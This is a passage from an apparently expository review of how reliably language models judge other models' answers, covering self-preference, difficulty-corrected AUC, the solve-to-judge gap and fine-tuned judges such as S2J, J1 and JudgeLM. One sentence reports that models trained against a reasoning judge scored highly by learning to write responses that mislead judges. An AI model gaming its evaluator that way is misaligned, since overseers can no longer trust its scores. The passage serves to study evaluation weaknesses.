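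Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, since better models deserve more approval and also tend to resemble capable judges. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge. It was at least 0.60 for the five judges with up to 27 billion parameters and at most 0.45 for the four larger ones, so the smaller judges were more prone to this favouritism. But even the large Qwen2.5-72B ranked two models wrongly, approving 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, at 51% against 41%.

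These results are consistent with judges approving answers that match their own, but they are correlational. Goel and colleagues note that showing causation would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. They also measured similarity only on multiple-choice answers.

Goel and colleagues also found, among 130 models, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They compared models of similar accuracy from different developers, so the trend is mainly a reason to worry about one leading model judging another, and less of a concern for weak judges. A weaker judge may share fewer of the leading model's mistakes, though it also makes more of its own.

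A developer can try to lower ρ by choosing a base model from a different family. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a verifier helps less when its solutions resemble those of the model it is checking, and that checking across families often works better than checking within one. Adding more judges helps less when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

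### Why question difficulty flatters a judge

A judge can have a high AUC without reading the responses, just by recognizing which questions are hard. Suppose a tested model answers 100 easy questions, 90 of them correctly, and 100 hard questions, 30 of them correctly. The judge approves every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one. It approves 90 of the 120 correct answers (75%) and 10 of the 80 wrong ones (12.5%), so its AUC is 0.81.

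Chen and colleagues remove the effect by comparing answers to the same question. The tested model answers each question several times, and the calculation uses only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. The judge in the example gives both answers in every such pair the same score, so its within-question AUC is 0.5. Anything a judge adds to its scores because a question looks easy also cancels out.

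However, many questions drop out because the tested model always gets them right or always gets them wrong, which leaves no pair of right and wrong answers to compare. For a very strong model, this may exclude most questions, and the result then describes only those on which the model is inconsistent. A confident mistake that the model makes every time would not count.

### How the limit held up in experiments

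Chen and colleagues tested the limit on answers from Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The main judge was the larger Claude Sonnet, but Haiku also judged. They measured each judge's solving ability by having it answer the questions itself. They recorded the judges' verdicts but didn't let them affect how Haiku's instructions were rewritten. The table compares the AUC the formula allows with the one they observed.

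| Questions | Judge | Solving ability | AUC limit | Observed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 27% | 0.54 | 0.49 (within question) |
| Factual questions, free text | Sonnet | 57% | 0.78 | 0.74 (within question) |
| Factual questions, free text | Haiku | 63% | 0.82 | 0.63 (within question) |
| GPQA-Diamond, four options | Sonnet | 63% | 0.75 | 0.74 (pooled) |
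| GPQA-Diamond, four options | Haiku | 54% | 0.69 | 0.79 (pooled) |

On research mathematics, Sonnet solved little more than the 20% of problems expected from guessing, and its verdicts were useless. On the factual questions, its AUC was 0.86 when Chen and colleagues pooled all the answers, but 0.74 when they compared answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty between questions accounted for a good part of its apparent skill.

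Haiku solved more of the factual questions than Sonnet did but was a worse judge of them. Haiku was judging its own answers, so shared mistakes are a natural explanation. If shared mistakes alone lowered AUC, then by the formula Haiku endorsed about 37% of the wrong answers and Sonnet about 10%. Chen and colleagues did not measure these rates directly, and random variation in Haiku's scores could account for some of the difference.

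Haiku exceeded the limit on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It had answered each question only once, so no two answers to the same question could be compared, and differences in difficulty between questions may have inflated the pooled figure. Seeing a worked response may also have helped Haiku, as a judge, to solve questions that it couldn't solve alone. If so, the limit is harder to test, because a judge's ability to solve a question while grading is higher than the ability measured beforehand. An upper limit is also an easy prediction to satisfy, since any sufficiently bad judge falls below it.

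Four judges from other developers showed a similar pattern. They solved 8% to 21% of the mathematics questions, with AUCs from 0.31 to 0.57, and 33% to 80% of the factual questions, with AUCs from 0.67 to 0.80. DeepSeek-V4-flash is the most informative because it did well on one set and badly on the other. It solved 73% of GPQA-Diamond with an AUC of 0.76, but 8% of the mathematics questions with an AUC of 0.31 (it ran out of space before answering most of the mathematics questions). Two small judges, DeepSeek-8B and Qwen-7B, had AUCs of 0.75 and 0.77 on the factual questions, above the limit of about 0.67 that the formula gives for judges that solve only a third of the questions. These AUCs were pooled and not corrected for difficulty. In the main experiments, that correction was at least 0.12 on such questions, which would be enough to bring both judges to about the limit or below.

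A developer applying the formula has to choose the right value of c, and published benchmark scores tend to be too high. Sonnet correctly answered 84% of the GPQA-Diamond questions it finished, but only 63% if unfinished questions count as wrong. It scored 55% on similar questions from a newer set, which it was less likely to have seen in training. With four options, a c of 0.84 implies an AUC limit of 0.89, and a c of 0.55 implies a limit of 0.70.

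Chen and colleagues also ran a small trial in which the judge decided which rewritten instructions to keep. They tested whether each judge's within-question AUC was clearly above 0.5. On the factual questions, a judge that passed this test never accepted a harmful rewrite but rejected 44% of the good ones, while a judge that failed accepted a third of the harmful rewrites. On mathematics, the judge also failed, and the final instructions scored 24%, compared with 35% when rewrites were accepted at random. On the factual questions, even the judge that passed did slightly worse than random acceptance, at 83% against 88%. Chen and colleagues did only two or three runs of each kind, so they make no claims about the size of these effects.

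The model applies only to questions with one correct answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence. It does not cover essays or advice, where there is no fixed set of answers and a good response need not match what the judge would have written. It also leaves open whether a judge that passes the test would remain reliable if a system kept optimising against its verdicts.

### Whether judges do better on questions they can solve

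Models that are better at solving problems are usually better judges, but this could be because stronger models are better at most things. A more direct test is to check whether a single judge gives better verdicts on the questions it answers correctly itself, since differences in general ability between judges can't affect that comparison.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested 11 judges on 21 tasks. The judges were mostly stronger than the three models they judged. All of them judged more accurately on questions they had solved than on those they hadn't, often by a wide margin, but this gap is misleading because the judges were lenient. For each judge, the share of responses it labelled correct was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. The tested model also tends to get right the questions that a judge can solve, so a lenient judge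 looks accurate on them regardless of what it knows.

To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated the correlation between solving a question and judging a response to it correctly, while holding constant whether the response was correct. They did this for each judge on each of three question sets. All 33 correlations were still positive but weak, with 25 below 0.3 and none above 0.5.

The latent-solver model predicts higher correlations than these. If a judge compared a response with its own answer, its verdict on a correct response would be right exactly when its own answer was right, so the correlation on those responses would be perfect. On wrong responses the correlation would be weaker, because a judge with a different wrong answer would still reject them. Some of the shortfall is probably noise, since a model may solve a question on one attempt and fail on the next. But when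 Lin and colleagues gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 exceeded 0.5. Judges evidently don't compare responses with their own answers consistently unless prompted to.

Making judges answer the question themselves doesn't always improve their verdicts. On MMLU-Pro, it helped only judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. Weaker judges judged better without their own answers, as Krumdick and colleagues' results would suggest.

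In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined what judges write before reaching a verdict. They used 15 models as both solvers and judges on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning problems. Judges often worked out their own solution and compared the response with it, as the latent-solver model assumes. When judges wrongly rejected a correct response to a hard problem, 39.1% of their explanations contained a mistake in the judge's own solution. The other wrongful rejections must have had some other cause.

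They also found that how much a judge benefits from being a better solver depends on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9 across judges. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at around 65%, and on hard problems in the other subjects it barely rose. A developer who replaces a weak judge with a somewhat better solver may therefore gain little on the hardest problems.

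An experiment by Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured a judge's ability by whether it could repair a faulty response, which suits requests with no single short answer. It worked as follows:

1. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, inserted an error into good responses to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. It might swap cause and effect, for example, or leave out a crucial condition.
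2. A small model, Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty response twice, once with feedback explaining the error and once without.
3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept the cases in which only the revision with feedback had removed the error, so that one response in each pair was clearly better.
4. Gemini 3 Flash judged these pairs without seeing the feedback.

Gemini 3 Flash chose the better revision 87.7% of the time when it could have repaired the error without help, and 72.2% of the time when it could repair the error only with feedback. The requests where it needed feedback may also have been harder to judge for other reasons, and there were at most 205 of them. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided whether each revision had removed the error. It agreed well with human annotators on a sample (κ = 0.81), but humans did not check every case.

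Gemini 3.1 Pro made those decisions after reading what the error was. It could recognise a repair when told what to look for, but without this information it picked the corrected one of two revisions by Gemini 3 Flash only 54.6% of the time. In the other cases it preferred the faulty revision or called a tie. It was right about 81% of the time on revisions by Qwen3-8B, presumably because many errors that were too hard for the small model were still easy for Gemini 3.1 Pro to see. Qwen3-8B was right only 67.6% of the time when it judged its own revisions.

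### Checks that don't need a solution

The latent-solver model does not account for easy local checks. Without knowing the right answer, a judge may notice that a probability is greater than 1, that a length is given in seconds, or that a formula gives nonsense when one of its variables is zero. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model underestimates the judge wherever such checks are available.

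A local check can make a large difference. A judge that can only guess at four-option questions has an AUC limit of 0.50. If a local check catches half of the wrong responses and never rejects a correct one, the judge would reach an AUC of ½ × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 0.75. This is slightly higher than the AUC of the latent solver that answers 60% of the questions correctly. Fine-tuning might teach such checks without making the judge a better solver.

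There is some evidence that models can catch their own errors even on hard mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), human annotators marked each step in solutions by three leading models, and each model then checked its own steps. The models consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. Accepting every step would only have made the two shares equal, so the models must have rejected more incorrect steps than correct ones. A judge that merely solved the problem again would probably repeat many of its own mistakes.

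However, local checks are likely to work worst on the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models' wrong solutions often contain surface errors such as self-contradictions, while strong models' wrong solutions tend to make a mistake early and then stay consistent with it. When judging mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct solution, its AUC would have fallen from 0.84 on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to about 0.59 on Qwen3-32B's.

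A larger judge did not solve this problem. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions, and the difference between the two judges shrank as the tested models became stronger. Qwen2.5-7B nearly matched GPT-4o on the stronger models because neither judge caught many of those models' errors.

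## What fine-tuning can add to a judge

Fine-tuning can get a judge to use abilities its base model already has, or it can add new ones. The difference matters most when the tested model is stronger than the judge. Many of the tested model's mistakes will then be on questions the judge can't answer, and better use of existing abilities does little to help the judge catch those mistakes.

### Splitting a judge's accuracy

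Suppose a judge has to choose between a correct and an incorrect response. Let s be the share of questions it can solve itself, g the solve-to-judge gap (the share of those solved questions on which it still gives the wrong verdict) and u its accuracy on the questions it can't solve. Then

accuracy = s × (1 − g) + (1 − s) × u.

A judge that solves 60% of the questions, has a gap of 20%, and guesses on those it can't solve (u = 0.5) has an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68%. If training removes the gap entirely, accuracy rises only to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. To reach 90%, the judge would have to solve 80% of the questions, or choose correctly on 75% of those it can't solve. With no gap and u at 0.5, the formula reduces to (1 + s)/2, which is also the latent-solver model's limit for free-text questions.

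Training the judge to solve problems can raise s, and so can letting it reason longer before its verdict. Giving it a reference answer has much the same effect as raising s to 100%. Local checks, which don't require a solution, can raise u. Seeing two responses side by side also helps, because if two solutions agree until the sixth line, the judge only has to decide which sixth line is right.

But u can also fall below 0.5. Suppose that on 30% of the questions the judge gets wrong, its own answer matches the incorrect response, so it picks that response. If it guesses on the rest, u is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the judge in the example is right only 74% of the time even without a gap. Training a judge to rely more on its own answers could both shrink g and lower u.

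### Questions a model can solve but not judge

*S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the gap. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the question asks for the sum of the coordinates of a point that must lie on y = f(x). Substituting gives f(8) = 2, so the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved this when asked directly. When asked to compare a response that gave 10 with one that gave 4, it praised the steps of the wrong response, criticised the right one for using (8, 2), and chose the wrong one.

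They measured the gap for 12 models on questions from MMLU-Pro, MATH and GPQA, using pairs of right and wrong responses from the PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) benchmark. The gap ranged from 13.9% to 37.3%. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter models. The first and fourth are general models, and under each are the judges that developers trained from it. Chen, Li and colleagues built RM-R1 (*RM-R1*, 2025), and other teams built the other judges.

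| Model | Solves | Judges correctly | Judges correctly when given the answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.3% | 60.0% | 82.6% | 37.3% |
| RISE-Judge | 47.1% | 60.5% | 87.4% | 34.9% |
| CompassJudger-2 | 46.9% | 63.6% | 86.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.6% | 64.2% | 82.9% | 30.2% |
| RM-R1 (distilled version) | 70.2% | 69.2% | 88.5% | 23.6% |
| RRM-7B | 69.3% | 69.5% | 91.5% | 25.6% |

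Training these models as judges did not make them better at solving questions. The two judges trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about three percentage points fewer questions than it did, and the other two stayed within a point of their base model. All four judged better than their base models, though RISE-Judge only barely. Nearly all of the improvement must therefore have come from using their existing abilities better, or from better verdicts on questions they couldn't solve.

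When Sun and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt, the six judges with 32 billion parameters were right 92.6% to 96.5% of the time. Only these larger judges fit Sun and colleagues' description of judges converging on about 95%, since the 7-billion-parameter judges ranged from 82.6% to 91.5%. No judge had to solve anything in this test, so the remaining errors came from misreading the responses or failing to apply the answer. The four trained judges beat their base models by 4 to 9 points here, so training seems to improve how well judges compare a response with a known answer.

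The formula gives an estimated u of about 57% on MMLU-Pro, 68% on MATH and 49% on GPQA for untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On MATH, the model was right on 66% of the pairs whose problem it could solve and 68% of those whose problem it couldn't, so being able to solve a problem made no visible difference to how accurately it judged. If training removed the gap and changed nothing else, the model's average accuracy on the three sets would rise from 60% to 78%.

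That figure is too optimistic, because some of the questions a model solves are lucky guesses. GPQA has four options, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 32% of the questions. If it either knew an answer or picked at random, it knew only about 9% of the answers and guessed another 23% correctly. A correct guess gives the model no knowledge to use when judging, so a judge that used everything it knew, and tossed a coin wherever it had guessed, would still have a gap of about 35% on GPQA. The measured gap was 44.5%, so lucky guesses probably account for most of it and unused ability for only a small part. On MATH, where answers are hard to guess, the gap of 33.7% is much better evidence of unused ability.

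### Rewarding the solution as well as the verdict

Sun and colleagues designed a training method, Solve-to-Judge (S2J), to reduce the gap. The judge must write its own solution, evaluate the two responses, and then give a verdict. It earns half a point if the verdict is right and another half if the solution is right. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring outputs more probable.

A program checks the solution when the question has a definite answer. For requests such as creative writing, a separate reward model scores the judge's own response and the two responses it is comparing. The judge earns the half point if its own response scores closer to the better response than to the worse one. Sun and colleagues use this rule only on pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. On other pairs, the judge can earn points only for its verdict.

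The training set had 20,000 pairs, which came from three sources:

- mathematics problems with right and wrong solutions;
- knowledge questions with checkable answers, for which Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the responses;
- pairs of responses that several human annotators had ranked consistently.

S2J raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 66.9% to 72.7%. Two of the benchmarks are the halves of PPE: Correctness, which has checkable answers, and Preference, which has human votes from Chatbot Arena. The other two, RewardBench and RMB, test whether a judge picks the preferred response on chat and safety tasks, and RewardBench also includes reasoning tasks. All the models compared with S2J in the table are also from the Qwen2.5-7B series.

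| Judge | Training pairs | PPE Correctness | PPE Preference | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | – | 56.7% | 60.4% | 66.9% |
| RM-R1 (distilled version) | 74,000 | 64.7% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| RRM-7B | 112,000 | 64.6% | 58.8% | 68.4% |
| RISE-Judge | 40,000 | 59.1% | 59.8% | 70.5% |
| CompassJudger-2 | not given | 58.0% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| RM-R1 (Instruct version) | 72,700 | 62.0% | 65.2% | 71.3% |
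| S2J | 20,000 | 65.5% | 64.3% | 72.7% |

S2J leads RM-R1 by only 1.4 points, and scores like these depend a good deal on how people run the test. On RMB, Sun and colleagues measured 72.9% for the Instruct version of RM-R1, while its developers reported 66.4%. The comparison is more convincing as evidence that S2J needs less data than as evidence that it judges better.

The gap fell from 37.3% to 21.1% after training. Sun and colleagues report this as a 16.2% reduction, and in one place call it relative, but it is a drop of 16.2 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. Coin-tossing alone would produce a gap of 50%, so before training the model behaved as if it used its knowledge on about a quarter of the questions it could solve and guessed on the rest. After training, it behaved as if it used its knowledge on 58% of them.

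Sun and colleagues also tested each reward alone and found that the two worked much better together. Rewarding only the verdict, as most other methods do, cut the gap to 30.4%. Rewarding only the solution increased the gap to 44.5% and made verdicts worse than before training, presumably because training didn't reward careful evaluation of the responses.

The increase in accuracy is about what we would expect if S2J only taught the model to use its existing ability. The untrained model solved about half the questions, so cutting the gap by 16.2 points should raise its accuracy by about 8 points. The gain on PPE Correctness was 8.8 points, although that benchmark also includes coding and instruction-following tasks on which Sun and colleagues did not measure the gap. They did not publish the trained model's solving accuracy, so it may also have become a somewhat better or worse solver.

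Sun and colleagues emphasise that no stronger model supplied reasoning for S2J to imitate. The training still relied on outside answer keys and human rankings to identify which responses were better, and these are hard to get for the hardest questions.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

Recent judges are mostly trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a variant of it. The judge writes several evaluations of the same pair, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If every evaluation earns the same reward, the judge learns nothing from that pair. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly strengthens reasoning that the judge already produces some of the time.

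In pairwise judging, a judge that doesn't understand a question still picks the right response half the time. If it guesses four times independently, at least one guess will be right in 15 cases out of 16. Training then rewards whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guess. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is much harder to produce by luck, which may be partly why S2J's second reward helps.

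The next table lists the best-known judges of this type and FARE, a judge from the software company Salesforce that uses a simpler method. The sources are *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), *RM-R1*, *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). *J1* also reports the figures for DeepSeek-GRM, a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sizes are in billions of parameters, and each score is for the largest version.

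| Judge | Size | Training data | Score | Model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 8 and 70 | 22,000 synthetic pairs | 93.3% on RewardBench | DeepSeek-R1 (size 671), 90.6% |
| RM-R1 (Instruct version) | 7 to 32 | about 73,000 pairs | 81.2% average on three benchmarks | GPT-4o, 77.7% |
| JudgeLRM | 3 and 7 | 100,000 pairs with GPT-4's scores | 78.3% agreement with people on PandaLM | DeepSeek-R1, 78.7% |
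| DeepSeek-GRM | 27 | 1.27 million judging examples, then 237,000 pairs | 62.2% on PPE | GPT-4o, 62.3% |
| FARE | 8 and 20 | 2.5 million examples | 84.4% on ProcessBench | GPT-5, 84.6% |

Each of these judges matches or beats a much larger or more expensive model on at least one test, but in most cases the result does not hold on other tests.

J1's training pairs are synthetic. For ordinary chat requests, Whitehouse and colleagues made bad responses by having a model slightly alter the request and answer the altered version, which gives a fluent response to the wrong question. For mathematics, the bad responses were solutions with wrong final answers. J1-70B beat OpenAI's o1-mini on five of six tests, but it beat DeepSeek-R1 only on RewardBench. Whitehouse and colleagues had used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, so J1's score there is the most likely to be too high. R1 was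 ahead on the human votes in PPE, by 68.0% to 66.3%, although Whitehouse and colleagues describe J1 as better than R1 on tasks without checkable answers. *JudgePanel* (2026) notes that J1's code and trained models are not public, which makes its results hard to check.

RM-R1 first learns to imitate explanations by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3, on about 8,700 pairs of responses, and then trains by reinforcement learning. It is prompted to sort each request into "chat" or "reasoning". For chat it writes a rubric and applies it, and for reasoning it solves the problem before looking at the responses. The explanations may have taught RM-R1 ways of reasoning that its base model lacked, so it is hard to tell how much of its ability was there to begin with.

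JudgeLRM is trained on the same GPT-4 labels as JudgeLM, but with reinforcement learning. With 7 billion parameters, it agreed with people on 78.3% of the PandaLM test set, compared with 73.6% for a judge of the same size trained by supervised fine-tuning. JudgeLRM matched DeepSeek-R1 on PandaLM, but it evidently isn't as good a judge in general, since it averaged only 64.3% on the benchmarks used for RM-R1, more than 13 points behind GPT-4o.

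The JudgeLRM experiments also suggest that supervised fine-tuning helps least where judging needs the most reasoning. Across PandaLM's five subject areas, supervised fine-tuning improved F1 less where more of the questions required reasoning, while the further gain from reinforcement learning was larger there. The pattern is plausible, but five areas are too few to establish a trend.

FARE uses repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning in the usual sense. In each round, the model writes four evaluations of each new training example. A program keeps one with the right verdict for fine-tuning, or discards the example if all four are wrong. The method therefore also works mainly by reinforcing what the model can already sometimes do. The training set covers five tasks, including pairwise comparison, judging with a reference and finding the first mistake in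 a worked solution.

Fine-tuning brought FARE-20B close to GPT-5 on one benchmark but left it far behind on another. On ProcessBench, where the judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematics solution, training raised its score from 73.9% to 84.4%, compared with 84.6% for GPT-5. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult response pairs, its score rose from 59.4% to 64.3%, compared with 84.9% for GPT-5. A likely explanation is that training can improve the careful step-by-step checking that ProcessBench tests, while JudgeBench more often requires the judge to know or work out the answer.

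Work in 2026 has focused on training small judges with more than a single right-or-wrong signal. *JudgePanel* describes a small judge trained with several rewards to reproduce the deliberations of a panel of models, replacing the panel. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a judge that reasons before giving its verdict learned from a stronger "gold-standard" judge. It was effective for training other models only if it had seen the stronger judge's reasoning as well as its verdicts. Even then, the models trained with it scored highly by learning to write responses that mislead judges, and these responses also did well on a widely used benchmark.

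### A small judge on a stronger model's responses

Few of the scores in the table show how well a judge evaluates a model stronger than itself. PandaLM's responses come from models released in 2023 or earlier, which are weak compared with JudgeLRM's base model. One response that JudgeLRM evaluated describes American history as "tumultuous and tumultuous". PPE contains responses from models of very different strengths.

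JudgeBench is more informative because GPT-4o wrote all 350 pairs of responses used in these tests, and it was far stronger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Whitehouse and colleagues trained to make the smaller J1. Training raised the Llama model's consistent accuracy, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders, from 32.3% to 42.0%. The figure reached 45.4% when the reward also required the right verdict in both orders. Random guessing would score 25%.

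Much of this gain came from consistency, as training made the judge much less sensitive to the order of the responses but only slightly better at identifying the right one. When each order is counted separately, the untrained model was right 67.4% of the time in one order and 42.3% in the other, an average of 54.9%. The two trained versions averaged 57.3% and 58.5%. Training therefore improved average accuracy by 2 to 4 points and consistent accuracy by 10 to 13.

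The pointwise version of J1-8B, which scores each response on its own, shows the same thing. Training raised its share of correctly ordered pairs from 46.3% to 57.7% and cut its share of ties from 26.9% to 8.0%. Among pairs without a tie, it was right about 63% of the time both before and after training. If each tie counts as half right, its accuracy rose from about 60% to 62%.

Fewer ties and less position bias will help a developer who needs a verdict on every pair. Both are also what one would expect if training mostly makes a judge use its ability more consistently, and on GPT-4o's responses J1-8B had little additional ability to use.

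Larger judges gained more. J1-70B's consistent accuracy on the same pairs was 60.0%, compared with 48.6% for its base model, Llama-3.3-70B, though GPT-4o was less clearly the stronger model in that case. GPT-4o was probably not stronger than FARE-20B's base model, which scored 73.9% on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9% for GPT-4o. FARE-20B's gain on JudgeBench was also only 17 more correct pairs out of 350.

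Whitehouse and colleagues also report an attempt to raise s directly. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the same two Llama models on 800,000 examples of R1's reasoning, without training them specifically as judges. This raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PPE Correctness from 65.7% to 71.1%, close to J1's 72.9%, but lowered its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 46.0%. Learning to reason better can thus improve a judge about as much as training it to judge, but the benefit may not appear unless the judge also learns to apply its reasoning to the responses.

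### Copying a teacher

JudgeLM's agreement with its teacher, GPT-4, illustrates a different limit. The largest version, with 33 billion parameters, reached just over 90%. Zhu and colleagues checked and re-annotated the test labels by hand, but they still report the result as agreement with GPT-4.

The rate at which a student agrees with its teacher doesn't show whether the student is more accurate than the teacher. Suppose every pair has one better response, the teacher identifies it 80% of the time, and the student agrees with the teacher on 90% of pairs. The student is right 90% of the time if it disagrees only where the teacher is wrong, and 70% of the time if it disagrees only where the teacher is right.

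A student can be better than its teacher if the teacher's mistakes are random. If GPT-4 gives the right verdict 80% of the time on some type of pair and errs at random otherwise, a student that learns to predict GPT-4's most likely verdict will be right on every pair of that type. But if GPT-4 is wrong 80% of the time on another type, such as confident but incorrect mathematics, the same student will learn to be wrong every time. The teacher's systematic mistakes therefore still limit the student, and training may even make them worse.

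JudgeLM beat its teacher, GPT-4, on one test with human labels. It agreed with people on 75.2% of the PandaLM test set, compared with 66.5% for GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues took the GPT-4 figure from the PandaLM paper. JudgeLM may have done better partly because it is more consistent. It gave the same verdict 91.4% of the time when the order of the responses was swapped, compared with 85.8% for GPT-4. During training, Zhu and colleagues swapped the order of the responses in some examples and changed the labels to match, which teaches the judge to ignore position even when the teacher doesn't.

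Even for the narrow task of imitating GPT-4's judgments, the size of the base model mattered more than the number of GPT-4 labels. The 33-billion-parameter JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 on 85.4% of pairs after training on only 3,500 examples. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 83.7% after training on 100,000, nearly 30 times as many.

### Whether training adds knowledge

One possible explanation is that the larger model knew more to begin with. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning can supply missing knowledge. They fine-tuned a model on factual questions, some with answers it already knew and some with new answers. The model learned the new facts more slowly than it learned to give the answers it knew, and as it learned them, it became more likely to answer other questions wrongly. Fine-tuning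 can therefore add facts, but it can also damage what the model already knows.

Training examples for judging are an especially poor source of facts. The judge could learn from a training pair when one railway branch line opened, but that would help only with later questions about the same line.

Zhu and colleagues noticed this problem in JudgeLM, which gave wrong verdicts when it lacked the relevant facts. They added reference answers to its training examples. Agreement with GPT-4 rose from 75.9% to 80.2% when the judge also received references during the test. Without references during the test, agreement was 75.7%, no better than when the judge was trained without them. The judge had learned to use the references it was given but had not absorbed knowledge that helped with new questions.

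Sun and colleagues' measurements of solving ability support the same conclusion, since none of the four 7-billion-parameter judges they compared solved problems noticeably better than its base model. They say that DeepSeek-GRM's developers addressed this by including a lot of general training data to improve problem-solving along with judging. DeepSeek-GRM still did worse on PPE than J1-70B, which was trained on far less data, but J1-70B also started from a model more than twice the size.

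Skills are easier to add than facts, because a skill applies to questions that were not in the training set. Xu and colleagues trained FARE-20B further on 15,000 pairs of programming responses, then tested it on judging the quality of software tests. Even gpt-oss-120B, a model six times the size, had a consistent accuracy of only 32% on this task. FARE-20B's original training had already put it almost 12 points ahead of its base model, and the further training added more than 10 points. It is hard to say whether the base model had this ability all along, since it could already read and write code and may only have needed practice at identifying what a given test would miss.

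## What narrow training takes away

Training a model on one kind of judging can damage its other abilities, such as following unfamiliar instructions. The damage matters more when the tested model is strong, because it can do many kinds of tasks and the judge's training data covers only some of them.

### Four judges on one another's tests

Huang and colleagues ran JudgeLM, PandaLM, Auto-J and Prometheus on one another's test sets. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare two responses, Prometheus to score one, and Auto-J to do both. The table's first three columns give the percentage of pairs on which a judge matched the test's labels, and the last gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the labels.

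| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The judges did worst when the format changed. Prometheus was right on only 24.6% of JudgeLM's pairs, which is worse than guessing. New data in a familiar format hurt performance less. On PandaLM's test, JudgeLM did almost as well as PandaLM, and Auto-J did better.

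Prometheus kept some ability to tell the responses apart. When Huang and colleagues had it score each response separately and compared the two scores, its accuracy on JudgeLM's pairs rose to 54.2%. Ties may account for some of the remaining shortfall, since a judge that scores from 1 to 5 will often give two responses the same score.

GPT-4 wrote the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, and Prometheus matched those labels better than the version of GPT-4 that Huang and colleagues tested. On the other two tests, which have human labels, GPT-4 beat all four judges.

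None of the four fine-tuned judges had trained on conversations with follow-up questions. On such conversations from MT-Bench, JudgeLM was right 48.7% of the time and the other three 52% to 55%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

### Polished wrong answers and new instructions

Huang and colleagues also used LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which only one response does what the user asked. In four of its five parts, the wrong response looks better, for example by being longer or more fluent. On one of those parts, JudgeLM chose the right response 23.1% of the time and GPT-4 64.2%. The other three fine-tuned judges scored between 16% and 23%. Guessing would give 50%, so all four fine-tuned judges must have preferred the polished response fairly consistently. This is a serious weakness when judging strong models, because their wrong answers are usually well written.

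Fine-tuning may not be the cause of this bias, though. Huang and colleagues did not run the base models on LLMBar, and they suggest that the bias may come from ordinary language-model training, which teaches a model to produce fluent text and perhaps to prefer it.

Huang and colleagues next tested whether the judges would follow a new instruction. They rewrote the prompts for Auto-J and Prometheus to ask about a single aspect of a response, such as factual accuracy or toxicity, and compared the results with those from the original general prompts. The specific prompts lowered the judges' accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, by at most about four points. The exception was Auto-J on SALAD-Bench, a safety test, where accuracy rose from 71.8% to 86.9%. Huang and colleagues describe performance as roughly unchanged, but the 15-point gain suggests that Auto-J could still act on some new instructions.

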